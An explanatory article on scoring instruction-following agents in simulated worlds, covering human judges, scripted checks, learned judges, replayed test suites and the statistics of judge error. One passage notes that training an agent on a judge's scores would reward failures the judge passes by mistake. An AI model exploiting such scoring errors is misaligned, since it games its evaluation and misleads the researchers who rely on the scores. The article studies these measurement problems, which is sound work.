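# Evaluating open-ended instruction following when no reward function exists

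## What it means to score an instruction without a reward function

An instruction-following agent is a program that controls a character in a simulated world and acts on requests in ordinary language. It receives the images a player would see on screen and a request such as "put the pillow next to the candle", and it outputs movements, mouse clicks or key presses several times a second. Researchers at DeepMind built one much-studied world, the Playhouse, a 3D house with randomly arranged rooms, furniture and toys. Agents there steer a virtual robot that can grasp objects and reply in text. Other agents play commercial video games. An episode is one run from a starting state to a time limit or an end condition, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in that run.

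Researchers usually train game-playing agents with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. It needs a reward function, a rule that takes what happened in the environment and returns a number measuring how well the agent did the task. In chess, the rule can return 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The agent plays many episodes, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to higher numbers more likely. The agent's average reward is also its test score, so evaluation uses the same definition of success that researchers chose before training.

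An arbitrary instruction doesn't come with a rule for scoring it. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2021) gave two reasons why nobody could program such a rule for the Playhouse: the space of possible interactions is vast and unpredictable, and what satisfies a request is often ambiguous or subjective. For example, one of their sample requests, "Bring food to the table so that we can eat", leaves unclear how much food is enough and whether a single lemon counts. Even for a plain verb like "lift", a programmer has to decide how high the object must rise and whether that height should depend on the object, as the team noted in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022). Scoring is harder still in commercial video games, because researchers usually can't read the game's internal state. Some requests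 also don't correspond to any state the game records, such as "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", an example from *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), which introduced DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA.

Behavioural cloning trains an agent without a reward function by teaching it to predict the actions that humans took in recorded play. Several of the best-known agents began that way. But a person or an automated evaluator still has to judge from the agent's trajectory whether it followed the instruction.

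### Four kinds of score

The most direct option is human judgment. A person either gives the agent instructions live and judges its responses (interactive evaluation) or judges a video of the episode afterwards. This works for almost any instruction, but it is slow and expensive.

A scripted check is hand-written code that uses the game's state, its on-screen text or the agent's actions to determine whether the agent succeeded. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), an early Playhouse paper, describes such checks as propositions about the physical state of the world that approximate human judgment. It limits them to very standard requests like "Pick up the X".

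A learned judge is a trained model that scores a trajectory against an instruction. Many recent judges are vision-language models, which take images or video along with text and output text or a score.

A standardised test suite fixes the situations and instructions in advance, so every agent faces the same ones. A person, a script or a model can do the marking, so test suites overlap with the other kinds of evaluation.

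All of these stand in for something nobody measures directly, namely whether the person who gave the instruction got what they wanted.

### How a passed test can miss the intention

A scorer can mark a failed attempt as a success (a false pass) or a successful attempt as a failure (a false fail). False passes are more interesting, partly because they can happen in so many ways.

Sometimes an unintended event triggers the check. One SIMA task in the game No Man's Sky was "open the exosuit menu". An agent pressing keys more or less at random will eventually open that menu, and a check that passes the episode as soon as the menu's text appears will count this as following the instruction. *SIMA 2* (2025), the report on SIMA's successor, therefore requires the text to stay on the screen for several seconds in tasks where that makes sense.

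An agent can also do the right thing without using the instruction. If a scene contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, the obvious action is to cut the carrot, so the SIMA researchers argue for testing several different instructions from the same starting state. Another safeguard is a no-language baseline, an agent that never receives the instruction. Its score shows how much of the score can be earned without the instruction. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case among software agents, a test of airline customer service in which some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. A household equivalent would be "leave the vase where it is", which an agent passes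 by standing still. Zhu and colleagues call the airline result a failure of task validity, because an agent could pass without the ability the task was meant to test. They distinguish this from a failure of outcome validity, in which a positive result does not mean that the agent did the task.

A check on the final result can also miss problems with how the agent achieved it. An agent may deliver the cup after knocking over the lamp, and a check on the cup's position won't register the lamp. SIMA's evaluators guarded against some of this. In many of their research environments' tasks, touching a distractor object ends the episode as a failure, and they told human judges to fail an agent that performed irrelevant actions first. But it isn't obvious how strict to be. *Don't Copy the Teacher* (Min, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studies a benchmark of household tasks that come with a dialogue. In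 one of its examples, the speaker explains that the fork is in the cabinet to the left of the refrigerator, but the agent takes a different fork from a table and passes. Whether that should count as a failure depends on why the speaker mentioned the cabinet, which may have been only to be helpful. One of the benchmark's scoring schemes was too strict because it treated the changes a human demonstrator had made as the goal. An agent could fail for not leaving the coffee machine off as the human had, though nothing in the dialogue asked for that. More than a third of the human demonstrations in the validation sets contained changes with no direct link to the dialogue.

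Stopping once a task is done is a separate skill, and a check that records a pass at the first success doesn't test it. For example, an agent asked to put a block on the table might do so, then pick it up again and leave with it. The check would still count this as a pass, even though the block is no longer on the table. The SIMA 2 evaluations address this in a subset of tasks by limiting how many actions the agent may perform after completion.

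The hardest cases are instructions with more than one reading. *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig et al., 2024) gives the example "Can you bring me a cup?" The speaker probably wants the dirty cup on the living room table if they are pulling on rubber gloves at the kitchen sink, but a clean cup if they are at the bathroom sink. A check that only tests whether the speaker is holding a cup would accept the wrong one in either situation.

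Their benchmark tests a narrower version of the problem, in which the doubt is mostly about places. The agent first explores a simulated house. Then an object changes place, or the person starts walking, and the agent receives an instruction with a hint: "Bring me a mug", say, and "I will be taking a bath", possibly in a house with several bathrooms. Min, Puig and colleagues tested an agent that used GPT-4o as its planner and gave it perfect perception, so that only its reasoning was at stake. In unfamiliar houses it scored 81 out of 100 when the object and its destination stayed put, 52 when the object had moved, and 38 when the person was moving. (The score gives less credit for a success by a roundabout route.)

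The benchmark's pass rule reflects a judgment about what people want. The object must reach the right place within 600 steps, but when the person's destination is clear, following them for more than 50 steps also counts as a failure, because the designers considered a robot that follows people unconditionally less useful. On validation tasks with a moving person, the GPT-4o agent succeeded 75% of the time when the destination was ambiguous and only 15% when it was clear, because it tended to conclude that it lacked evidence and keep following. A designer who didn't mind being followed would have set a different rule and reported a different success rate. Min, Puig and colleagues could score the tasks because they fixed the intended destination when they generated each one, whereas a free-form request from a stranger comes with no recorded answer.

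### Statistics for comparing a score with human judgment

Human judgment is the nearest thing to a standard, so the natural test of any substitute score is how well it agrees with people. The score can agree by ranking agents in the same order as people do, or by matching their judgments of individual episodes.

Spearman rank correlation answers the question about order. Rank the agents by each score, take the difference d between each agent's two ranks, and compute

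1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of agents and there are no ties. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values near 0. Suppose human partners rank five agents A, B, C, D, E, and a scripted test ranks them B, A, D, C, E. Four agents are off by one place, the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The statistic ignores the size of the scores, so a test could report double the true success rate for every agent and still get a perfect 1. It also treats a swap of the two best agents exactly like a swap of the two worst, which is awkward for anyone who wants to know which agent is best.

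For single episodes, plain accuracy is misleading when successes are rare. If 10 of 100 episodes succeeded, a judge that marks every episode a failure is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the share of true successes that a judge passes and the share of true failures that it fails. The judge in this example gets (0% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 50%, the same as random guessing would average.

F1 combines precision (the share of passes that are true successes) with recall (the share of true successes that pass). It equals twice the true passes, divided by twice the true passes plus the false passes plus the false fails. A judge that is right on 80% of successes and 80% of failures always has a balanced accuracy of 80%, but its F1 depends on how common success is. With 10 successes in 100 episodes, it passes 8 of them and 18 failures, so its F1 is 16/36, or 0.44. With 50 successes in 100, it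 passes 40 of them and 10 failures, so its F1 is 80/100, or 0.80. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows the share of successes in the test set.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds in *Balanced Accuracy* for choosing judges by balanced accuracy. In 100,000 simulated scenarios, choosing this way selected the judge that best ranked the competing models 75% of the time, compared with 62% for F1. They drew the simulated judges' error rates at random, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to real judges.

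### What an imperfect judge does to a success rate

Even a good judge distorts the rate it reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the arithmetic for language models that grade answers, and it holds equally for a script or a person with a video player:

observed success = (share of true successes passed × true success rate) + (share of true failures passed × true failure rate).

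Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports a balanced accuracy close to this for the people who marked Playhouse videos. If an agent truly succeeds 40% of the time, the observed success rate is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42%, which is close to the true rate. If it truly succeeds 5% of the time, the observed rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14%, almost three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the counted successes are false.

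| True success rate | Observed success rate | Share of counted successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 68% |
| 20% | 26% | 31% |
| 40% | 42% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 74% | 3% |
| 95% | 86% | under 1% |

When the true success rate is low, the judge has many failures it can pass by mistake, so the score is too high, whereas at high true rates it is too low. For this judge, the two errors cancel at a true rate of 50%, but that crossover depends on the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues work through a judge that passes 30% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, which puts the crossover at 75%. Scores are inflated most on hard instructions, which agents mostly fail.

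Running the formula backwards gives the true success rate, which is the observed rate minus the share of failures the judge passes, divided by the share of successes it passes minus the share of failures it passes. An observed 14% gives (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%, which is the true rate. But this correction, which Lee and colleagues take from epidemiology, needs good estimates of the judge's errors, and those come from episodes that humans have labelled. If the judge passes 12% of failures rather than 10%, the same observed 14% corresponds to a true rate of about 2.6%.

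A benchmark can rank agents usefully even when its percentages are well off. Collot and colleagues show that an imperfect judge multiplies the true difference between two agents by a constant, which is the share of successes it passes minus the share of failures it passes. For the 90% judge, the constant is 0.8. Agents with true success rates of 5% and 15% would score 14% and 22%, so the better agent still ranks higher, but its score is only about 1.6 times the other's instead of three times. It takes more episodes to distinguish the smaller gap from chance, but with enough of them the ranking is correct.

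All this assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every agent, which it might not. For example, an agent that presses many keys will trigger more on-screen text by accident than one that presses few. Suppose agent A succeeds 30% of the time and agent B 35%, and the judge passes 90% of successes for both, but 25% of A's failures and only 10% of B's. Then A scores 44.5% and B scores 38%, even though B is the better agent. Training an agent on a judge's scores could have a similar effect, because it rewards whatever the judge passes, including failures.

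Such a reversal has occurred in real data, though with written answers and not in a 3D world. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models on biology questions with known answers. The first was actually better by 4.8 percentage points, but two judge models scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than the second, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. This happened because both judges were much worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers when the answers came from the first model. Correcting the scores with a single set of error rates for both models increased the apparent deficits to 33 and 22 points. Checking whether a judge treats two agents alike requires human labels for each agent, which is much of the labour the judge was supposed to save.

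## Playhouse agents scored by live human partners, action prediction and scripted tasks

DeepMind's team first used the Playhouse to record pairs of people playing what it calls language games, and later used the same method as its main way of scoring agents. One player, the setter, types instructions or questions, and the other, the solver, carries them out or answers. In a prompted game, the setter sees a general cue, such as "Ask the other player a question about the existence of an object", looks around the house and turns the cue into a specific request. One setter given that cue asked whether there was a blue duck in a room with no furniture. In a free-form game, the setter makes up the request, though it should resemble the prompted ones. One setter told the solver to take any object and use it to hit a tennis ball off a stool so that the ball rolled near the clock.

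The prompts were a compromise between free play, in which the team expected players to settle into a few habits, and complete scripts, which would have required the researchers to foresee everything worth asking. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports that this approach produced almost three years of play in five-minute episodes, with about 779,000 different instructions. A typical episode contained four instructions, each taking around 39 seconds.

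The team trained its agent MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent) on the solver's side of these recordings, mostly by behavioural cloning. The rest of the training was self-supervised, with labels taken from the data itself. MIA received pairs of images and instructions, some from the same episode and some shuffled between episodes, and had to classify each pair as matched or shuffled.

MIA's predecessors, the agents in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* a year earlier, operated in a single room, the Playroom, and had two minutes to carry out one instruction. The team scored them using simple statistics (for example, whether the agent first lifted the same object as a human had), six scripted tasks, human ratings of videos, live sessions with human setters, and a model trained to predict the human ratings. The live sessions produced 27,895 rated episodes across four agents, and the best agent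 succeeded 59% of the time. People other than the setters watched recordings of these sessions and decided whether the agent had done what the setter asked. For MIA, the setters judged success themselves.

### Live human partners

In an interactive evaluation of MIA, a person plays the setter for five minutes, gives the agent about three and a half instructions on average, and marks each interaction as a success or a failure. MIA succeeded over 70% of the time. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) report in *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* that this is 75% of the success rate of human solvers, which implies a human rate of at least 93%. The paper's abstract says that the agent succeeds "75% of the time", but that figure is the ratio to human performance. The setters gave MIA the sort of requests they had given human partners and did not try to make it fail, so its success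 rate describes cooperative use.

The sessions take a lot of human time. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* puts the requirement at about 2,200 episodes per agent, or more than 180 hours of play at five minutes each. Comparing ten versions of an agent would take more than 1,800 hours.

The large number of episodes keeps the random error small. With 2,200 independent verdicts and a true success rate of 70%, the standard error is about one percentage point. But setters choose their instructions while watching the agent and tend to give easier ones to weaker agents, a bias that more episodes don't reduce. For example, someone who has just seen a robot fail to find the bathroom is unlikely to ask it next to arrange the toys by colour.

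The effect can be large enough to hide a real difference. Suppose agent A succeeds on 90% of easy instructions and 50% of hard ones, while agent B succeeds on 80% and 30%. If setters give each agent an even mix, A scores 70% and B scores 55%. But if setters notice B struggling and 80% of the instructions they give it are easy, B also scores 70% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%). If 90% of B's instructions are easy, it scores 75%, more than A.

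| Share of easy instructions given to B | B's score | A's score with an even mix |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 75% | 70% |

If every instruction had a known difficulty, a researcher could reweight the scores to a common mix. The team did something like this in 2020 for its video ratings, weighting each type of prompt by how often it occurred in the human recordings. This corrects for a setter who asks one agent to lift things and another to build rows, but not for one who asks the first agent to lift "the ball" and the second to lift the smaller of two balls behind the sofa, since both requests come from the same prompt.

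Research on image generators shows that people readily adapt to a model without knowing which one they have. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,893 people to either the older DALL-E 2 or versions of the newer DALL-E 3, and asked them to reproduce a target image by writing at least ten prompts. People with the newer model came closer to the target. When the researchers ran prompts written for the old model on the new one, they got only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the better model.

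In that experiment, adaptation widened the gap between the models because everyone had a fixed target and more ambitious prompts worked better with the better model. A Playhouse setter has no fixed target and can ask for less, so adaptation there is more likely to narrow the gap. In both cases, giving different models the same inputs separates the person's contribution from the model's.

Setters can also help an agent after giving the instruction. In 2020 the best agent scored 59% with live setters and 57% when the team replayed a recorded setter's movements and words. The team tentatively suggested that the agent did better with live setters because they can react to it, for example by staying out of its way.

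### Predicting what a person did

A much cheaper measure needs no new play at all. The researchers set aside some recordings of human solvers during training, then show the agent what the human saw at each step and check how much probability it gives to the action the human took. The score for a recording of T steps is the log-probability

ln π(a₁ | o₁) + ln π(a₂ | o₁, o₂) + … + ln π(a_T | o₁, …, o_T),

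where oₜ is what the solver saw and heard at step t, aₜ is what the human did, and π is the probability that the agent assigns to that action. A perfect prediction would score 0, and worse predictions give more negative numbers. Apart from its sign and some averaging, this is the quantity that behavioural cloning optimises, so a researcher gets it almost for free.

One problem with action prediction is that it counts every step equally. Players in the Playhouse recordings idled 69% of the time on average, and an instruction like "pick up the duck" might depend on a single grasp among several hundred steps. An agent can improve its score as much by predicting one more idle step as by predicting the grasp.

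*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* uses the example of a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction where only one turn leads to the goal. Suppose the human takes 99 steps along the corridor and then turns left towards the goal. Agent A gives 95% probability to each correct step in the corridor but only 10% to the left turn. Agent B gives 90% to each correct action, including the left turn, and its remaining probability in the corridor goes to harmless pauses. A's log-probability is 99 × ln 0.95 + ln 0.1, or about −7.4, and B's is 100 × ln 0.9, or about −10.5. A therefore scores better, even though it takes the wrong turn nine times out of ten.

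Log-probability also penalizes an agent for doing the task differently from the human. If the human walked around the left side of the table, an agent that prefers the right side scores lower, although either route would get it to the duck.

Action prediction also doesn't test whether an agent can recover from its own mistakes. During the test, each new image comes from the human's recording, so an agent that would have walked into a wall is back on course at the next step. In a real episode it would stay at the wall, perhaps in a position that no human recording contains. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* cites a theoretical result on how far such errors can compound. If an imitator mispredicts actions at a rate ε, its shortfall on a task of T steps can grow as fast as εT², whereas it would grow only as εT if each mistake affected a single step. Two agents with similar prediction errors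 can therefore differ a great deal in how well they recover.

In DeepMind's experiments, agents that predicted human actions better did not always perform better. In 2020, the two agents that had also trained by interacting in the room predicted human actions worse than those trained on recordings alone, but did better on scripted tasks and with human judges. When the team stopped training MIA at the lowest loss on held-out recordings, a standard way to avoid overfitting, the agents did worse in every case than those trained longer, both on scripted tasks and with live partners. Larger versions of MIA had almost the same total held-out loss as smaller ones, but people found them clearly more successful. Relying on the loss would have led a researcher to stop training too early and see little reason to build a bigger agent.

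### Scripted tasks

The scripted tasks at least require the agent to act. A program places the agent in a random room, gives it an instruction from a template such as "Put an X near a Y", and runs a scripted check on what happens. The table gives the rules and success rates from *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, including the rates for two baselines, one that could not see the room and one that never received the instruction.

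| Task | What counts as success | Humans | Best agent | No vision | No language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Within 1 m of the target in 30 seconds | 84% | 69% | 17% | 19% |
| Lift | Right object raised above 1 m, with no wrong object picked up first | 93% | 79% | 0% | 4% |
| Position | X within 1 m of Y at any moment | 65% | 37% | 2% | 12% |
| Colour | First reply is on the list of accepted colours | 73% | 57% | 14% | 4% |
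| Existence | Correct yes or no | 80% | 72% | 56% | 3% |
| Count | Correct number, from zero to five | 85% | 28% | 28% | 2% |

The human column shows that people failed more than a third of their attempts to put one object near another, though the task is easy. The team had given them no feedback during play, and it attributes the failures to people's sense of when they had finished, which didn't always match the programmed definition. Someone who leaves a ball 1.2 metres from the bed may reasonably think it is near. Agents trained to imitate such people will learn the same habits and lose marks for them.

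The one-metre rule for lifting suits a teddy bear better than a table. A programmer could write a separate threshold for each object, but would then have to do the same for "near", "behind" and "in a row".

Spoken answers are even harder to score, because the programmer has to anticipate what a correct speaker might say. MIA scored poorly when asked about the colours of things in a room, but the team couldn't conclude that it was bad at recognising colours, because a speaker could reasonably call a blue object "light blue", "cyan" or "sky blue". When the team later corrected the scoring rule for its counting task, the score changed by up to 30%. A scripting error that large could easily exceed the difference between two versions of an agent.

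The counting questions also show why the baselines matter. The best agent of 2020 and the agent that couldn't see both got 28% of the answers right. Zero, one and two were the most common correct answers, so an agent could do that well by guessing small numbers. On the existence questions, the blind agent reached 56% because roughly half the answers were yes. The best agent's 72% was only 16 points higher.

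Even perfect scripts would cover very little, because six templates stand in for hundreds of thousands of different human instructions, and none of them asks the agent to build something, tidy a room or do two things in order. Choosing agents by a single task makes this worse. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* points out that a mute agent could come top on a manipulation task. That agent could not tell a person what colour the duck was. Averaging over several tasks would penalise the mute agent, but the average would then depend on how many speaking and moving tasks the researchers happened to write.

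The gap also appears in training. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), agents trained with scripted checks as the reward did well on the scripted tasks but poorly on requests from people.

### How closely the cheap measures follow live judgment

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compares the measures across a range of agents. The Spearman rank correlation with interactive evaluation was 0.46 for log-probability and 0.64 for the scripted tasks. In a ranking of ten agents, a correlation of 0.64 means that agents are out of place by about 2.4 positions (root mean square), and 0.46 means about 3 positions. A random order would put them out by about 4.

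Both measures can distinguish a very poor agent from a decent one, but among competent agents they are weak predictors of which one people will find more successful. The average hides this difference, which matters more to anyone building agents. The scripted tasks probably looked better in 2020 because the agents being compared differed enough for a rough measure to detect. The four agents in that study's live sessions had success rates in the video ratings ranging from 20%, for one trained by plain behavioural cloning, to 57%. Averaging scores on the six scripted tasks in the table's source puts those four agents in the same order as the human raters did.

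Once agents can all walk to the right room and pick up the right object, they differ in other ways, such as how they handle unusual wording or requests with several parts. The templates don't test these abilities, and thousands of routine steps dominate the log-probability. Both measures are therefore least informative when a team is trying to improve an agent that is already good.

### Live judgment as a gold standard

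*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* calls large-scale interaction with people the "gold standard" for testing agents, with good reason. Only the setter knows what the instruction meant, so nobody else's verdict can fully replace theirs. In one episode between two humans, the setter was looking at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also beside the table. The paper counts this as a success because the keyboard fits the words. But the setter had presumably meant the aeroplane, and an outside judge who saw only the solver's view could not have known that.

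Human verdicts still contain errors. When several people in the 2020 study rated the same human episode from video, individual ratings matched the majority about 88% to 92% of the time, depending on whether they were judging setters or solvers. Two raters picked at random would agree somewhat less often, because each rater's own vote helped form the majority. The team attributed the disagreements partly to real ambiguity, such as what counts as near, and partly to misreading and inattention, but did not try to separate the two. A live setter knows what they intended but can still misread or lose attention.

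These errors seem small enough to tolerate, but the drift in instructions is a more serious objection because it affects what we are comparing.

A setter judges whether a particular agent satisfied a particular request. A success rate averages these judgments, but setters choose their requests partly in response to the agent, so two agents' rates may come from different tests. The MIA team described live evaluation as high-variance and inconsistent, and noted that people may change what they ask for over time.

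This also affects how to read the correlations of 0.46 and 0.64, which measure agreement with a ranking that has its own distortions. If setters went easy on the weaker agents, even a perfect measure of ability would disagree with the live ranking in places, and some of the disagreement now blamed on the scripted tasks would be due to the live sessions. We can't tell how much from the correlations alone. But there is other evidence against relying on action prediction and scripted tasks, since a script that fails people for their idea of "near" is wrong regardless of the live ranking.

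Live judgment therefore has a strong claim to be the standard for a single request, but a weaker claim as a way of ranking agents whose scores are close, because setters can choose a different test for each agent. DeepMind's next evaluation removed that freedom but kept human judges, replaying the same recorded scenes to every agent and having people judge the results.

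## The Standardised Test Suite: replayed scenes judged from video

DeepMind's team called this evaluation the Standardised Test Suite, and introduced it in May 2022 in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* replayed only the setter for its video ratings, and had to leave out prompts such as "hand me" because a recorded setter can't cooperate with the solver. The test suite also replays the solver until the setter gives the instruction.

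### From a recorded scene to a score

The researchers start by choosing scenes that are typical of the behaviour they want to test. In DeepMind's published example, one person told another to "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". The solver has to pick up the pillow, work out which candle is to the right of the yellow one, and touch that candle with the pillow.

To test an agent on this scene, the simulator restores the house to its recorded starting state and replays both players. During the replay, the agent receives the images and words that the human solver received, but the simulator carries out the human's recorded actions instead of the agent's. This gives agents with a memory the context that the human had. MIA has a network that carries information from one step to the next, and by the time the setter mentions the candles, that network has processed the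 same tour of the room. Without this context, an agent might have to search for a pillow that the human had already walked past.

The agent takes over once the setter has given the instruction. From then on, its own actions take effect, and the simulator records what happens. The team calls this recording a continuation.

An annotator who took no part in the scene then watches the recording and marks it as a success or a failure. An agent's score is the share of its continuations that annotators marked as successes, and the team ranks agents by that score. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) reused these marks in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* and mention that annotators also recorded the frame at which an agent succeeded.

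In DeepMind's illustration, one agent touches the correct candle with the pillow, another picks up the yellow candle instead of the pillow, and a third touches the cushion instead of the candle. An annotator can spot either error in seconds, whereas a scripted check would need a rule for whose viewpoint defines "right of". Answers to questions can be even harder to check with a script. DeepMind's summary of *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* contrasts "Who won this game of Go?", which a program can answer by counting stones, with "What are you looking at?", where the right answer may depend on the size of the objects or on whether the speaker is joking.

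But the annotator doesn't know everything the setter knew. In the candle instruction, "with pillow" could also describe the yellow candle (the one that has a pillow next to it), in which case the solver should touch the object next to the candle without using the pillow. The team's examples treat the pillow as the tool, which is probably what the setter meant, but an annotator has to infer that from the words and the video.

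### Ten attempts at each of 160 scenes

The suite has ten scenes in each of 16 behaviour categories, and an agent attempts every scene ten times, for 1,600 continuations per agent. Repetition is useful because these agents draw their actions at random from the probabilities they compute, so the same agent may reach for the pillow on one attempt and the yellow candle on the next.

The precision of the final percentage depends on whether it is meant to describe performance on these 160 scenes or on other scenes of the same kinds. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its continuations, and its success rate varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The standard error is then about one point for these 160 scenes, but it rises to about 2.6 points for other scenes of the same kinds, nearly all of which comes from having only 160 scenes. Making a hundred attempts at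 each scene instead of ten would only reduce the 2.6 points to 2.4. Comparisons between two agents are more precise, because both face the same scenes and much of the variation cancels.

The suite needed less than a sixth of the human hours that interactive evaluation did, and the team could test 5.5 times as many agents a month. Live evaluation took a little over 180 hours of play per agent, so a sixth would be about 30 hours, or just over a minute per continuation. Much of the saving probably comes from annotators being able to skip through a video, while a live setter has to wait as the agent wanders around the house.

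The team evaluated more than 500 agents this way. Live sessions for that many would have taken some 90,000 hours.

DeepMind's summary compares the suite with ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people labelled once and researchers have since used to test many image classifiers. Researchers can also reuse the suite's scenes, but they need new marks for each new agent because every agent behaves differently. The team reported that early experiments suggested a model might be able to take over the marking.

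A team that always keeps the top scorer on this fixed test will overestimate its progress. If 500 equally good agents took the test, each with a standard error of one point, luck alone would put the best score about three points above that agent's true rate. The team's agents may also gradually specialise in the test's 160 scenes.

### An agent that cannot see

The team also tested an agent that received the instructions but no images. It did passably on questions by guessing, but failed almost completely on physical instructions.

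In the 2020 video ratings, a blind solver succeeded in only 2.3% of episodes, according to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. An agent that can't see will hardly ever find a pillow, carry it to the candles and touch the correct one by luck, so a decent score on these physical tasks requires sight. The low score also suggests that annotators rarely pass an obvious failure. If they had passed one in ten of the blind solver's failures by mistake, it would have scored at least 10%. They may well be more lenient with near misses, which a blind agent seldom produces.

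For questions, as for the scripted tasks, the blind agent's score is a better baseline than zero. Running each scene ten times doesn't correct for guessing, because an agent that always says yes will be right all ten times wherever the answer is yes. Suppose a category contained ten yes-or-no questions, with each answer set by a coin flip. There is a 17% chance that at least seven answers would be yes, in which case this agent would score 70% or more without looking at anything.

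A single total score hides this. If half the categories were questions and a blind agent got 40% of them right, it would score 20% overall even if it couldn't carry out any physical requests. Separate scores for questions and physical instructions would show the problem.

### Why people scored only 73%

Human solvers scored about 73% on the suite, which looks low for tasks like touching a candle with a pillow. The researchers examined a sample of 100 human episodes that annotators had marked as failures. They attributed 41 of these to annotator mistakes, rigid criteria or ambiguity, with no single cause accounting for more than 15.

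Since 27% of human episodes failed, reversing 41% of those failures would add about 11 percentage points, raising the human score to about 84%. With a sample of 100, the figure could reasonably be anywhere from 81% to 87%.

Even then, 84% is an upper bound, because the sample contained only failures. Annotators presumably also passed some failed human attempts. If they pass 10% of true failures, the human success rate falls to about 82%. If a judge is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures, Lee and colleagues' correction gives about 79%.

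Du and colleagues put the annotators' balanced accuracy at around 88% and attribute the shortfall to disagreement between raters. A measure based on disagreement can't detect a misreading that most raters share, so the annotators may judge what setters wanted less accurately than this figure suggests.

Annotator errors also can't explain the whole gap. In the MIA study, live setters judged human solvers successful at least 93% of the time, which is still nine points above the ceiling. The chosen scenes may be harder than the average request. Live setters may also be more forgiving, or better at recognising that they got what they wanted.

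An agent that scored 73% would match the human score, but it would match human ability only if annotators wrongly failed agents as often as they wrongly failed people. Suppose annotators were wrong about 41% of the human failures but only 10% of the agent's, because the agent's failures tend to be more blatant. Correcting those mistakes would raise the human score to 84% and the agent's to 76%. Annotators could also be wrong about more of the agent's failures than the human ones. The only way to find out is to examine a sample of the agent's failures as carefully as the team examined the human ones.

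Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found a similar problem in language benchmarks where systems had overtaken people. The human score on SQuAD1.1, a reading test, came from marking one worker's answer against other workers' answers, so honest disagreement lowered it. The best systems finished 8.3 points ahead. Some later guidelines are stricter. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, reports should give the statistical uncertainty of any human baseline and any differences between the human test and the AI's.

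### What a replay leaves out

After the takeover, the agent has no live partner, so if it asks "which candle?", nobody answers, and an annotator will probably fail it for not touching one. MIA does sometimes ask clarifying questions, and a live setter who had phrased an instruction badly might prefer a question to a wrong guess. The suite therefore penalises what may be the most helpful response to an ambiguous request.

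The team later used replayed setters for training in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where it acknowledged this weakness but found replay a useful starting point. It also took a first step towards a setter model trained to imitate people, which could react to the agent. Such a model would help with clarifying questions but might bring back some of the variation the suite was designed to remove.

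The replayed actions also come from a human player, so the agent always takes over a room as a person left it. In a live session, an agent that knocks the yellow candle off the table during the first request has to deal with the consequences during the second. The suite's score therefore doesn't measure how an agent's mistakes accumulate over five minutes.

The method also needs a simulator that can restore a scene exactly. The team conceded that this is hard to do in robotics, where someone would have to put every object back in place. The team's later reward model learned from judgments about different moments in the same recording, so nobody had to repeat a scene.

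Outside researchers can't run the original test because DeepMind didn't release its tools. In its summary, DeepMind said the team hoped others would use the "methodology and system design" instead. Other researchers can build a similar suite for their own simulators, but they still can't check the original 160 scenes or the annotators' marks.

The scenes also differ in difficulty. This doesn't favour any agent when all face the same scenes, but a scene that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't affect the ranking. If half the scenes were like that, the other 80 would determine the order. A later version with 162 scenes used sessions in which people had deliberately tried to challenge the agent. That should leave fewer trivial scenes but make the success rate less informative about ordinary requests.

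### What a rank correlation of 0.81 establishes

The suite's Spearman correlation with interactive evaluation was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the scripted tasks and 0.46 for action prediction. For ten agents, a correlation of 0.81 means the two rankings differ by about 1.8 positions per agent (root mean square). If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the suite orders about one pair of agents in five differently from interactive evaluation.

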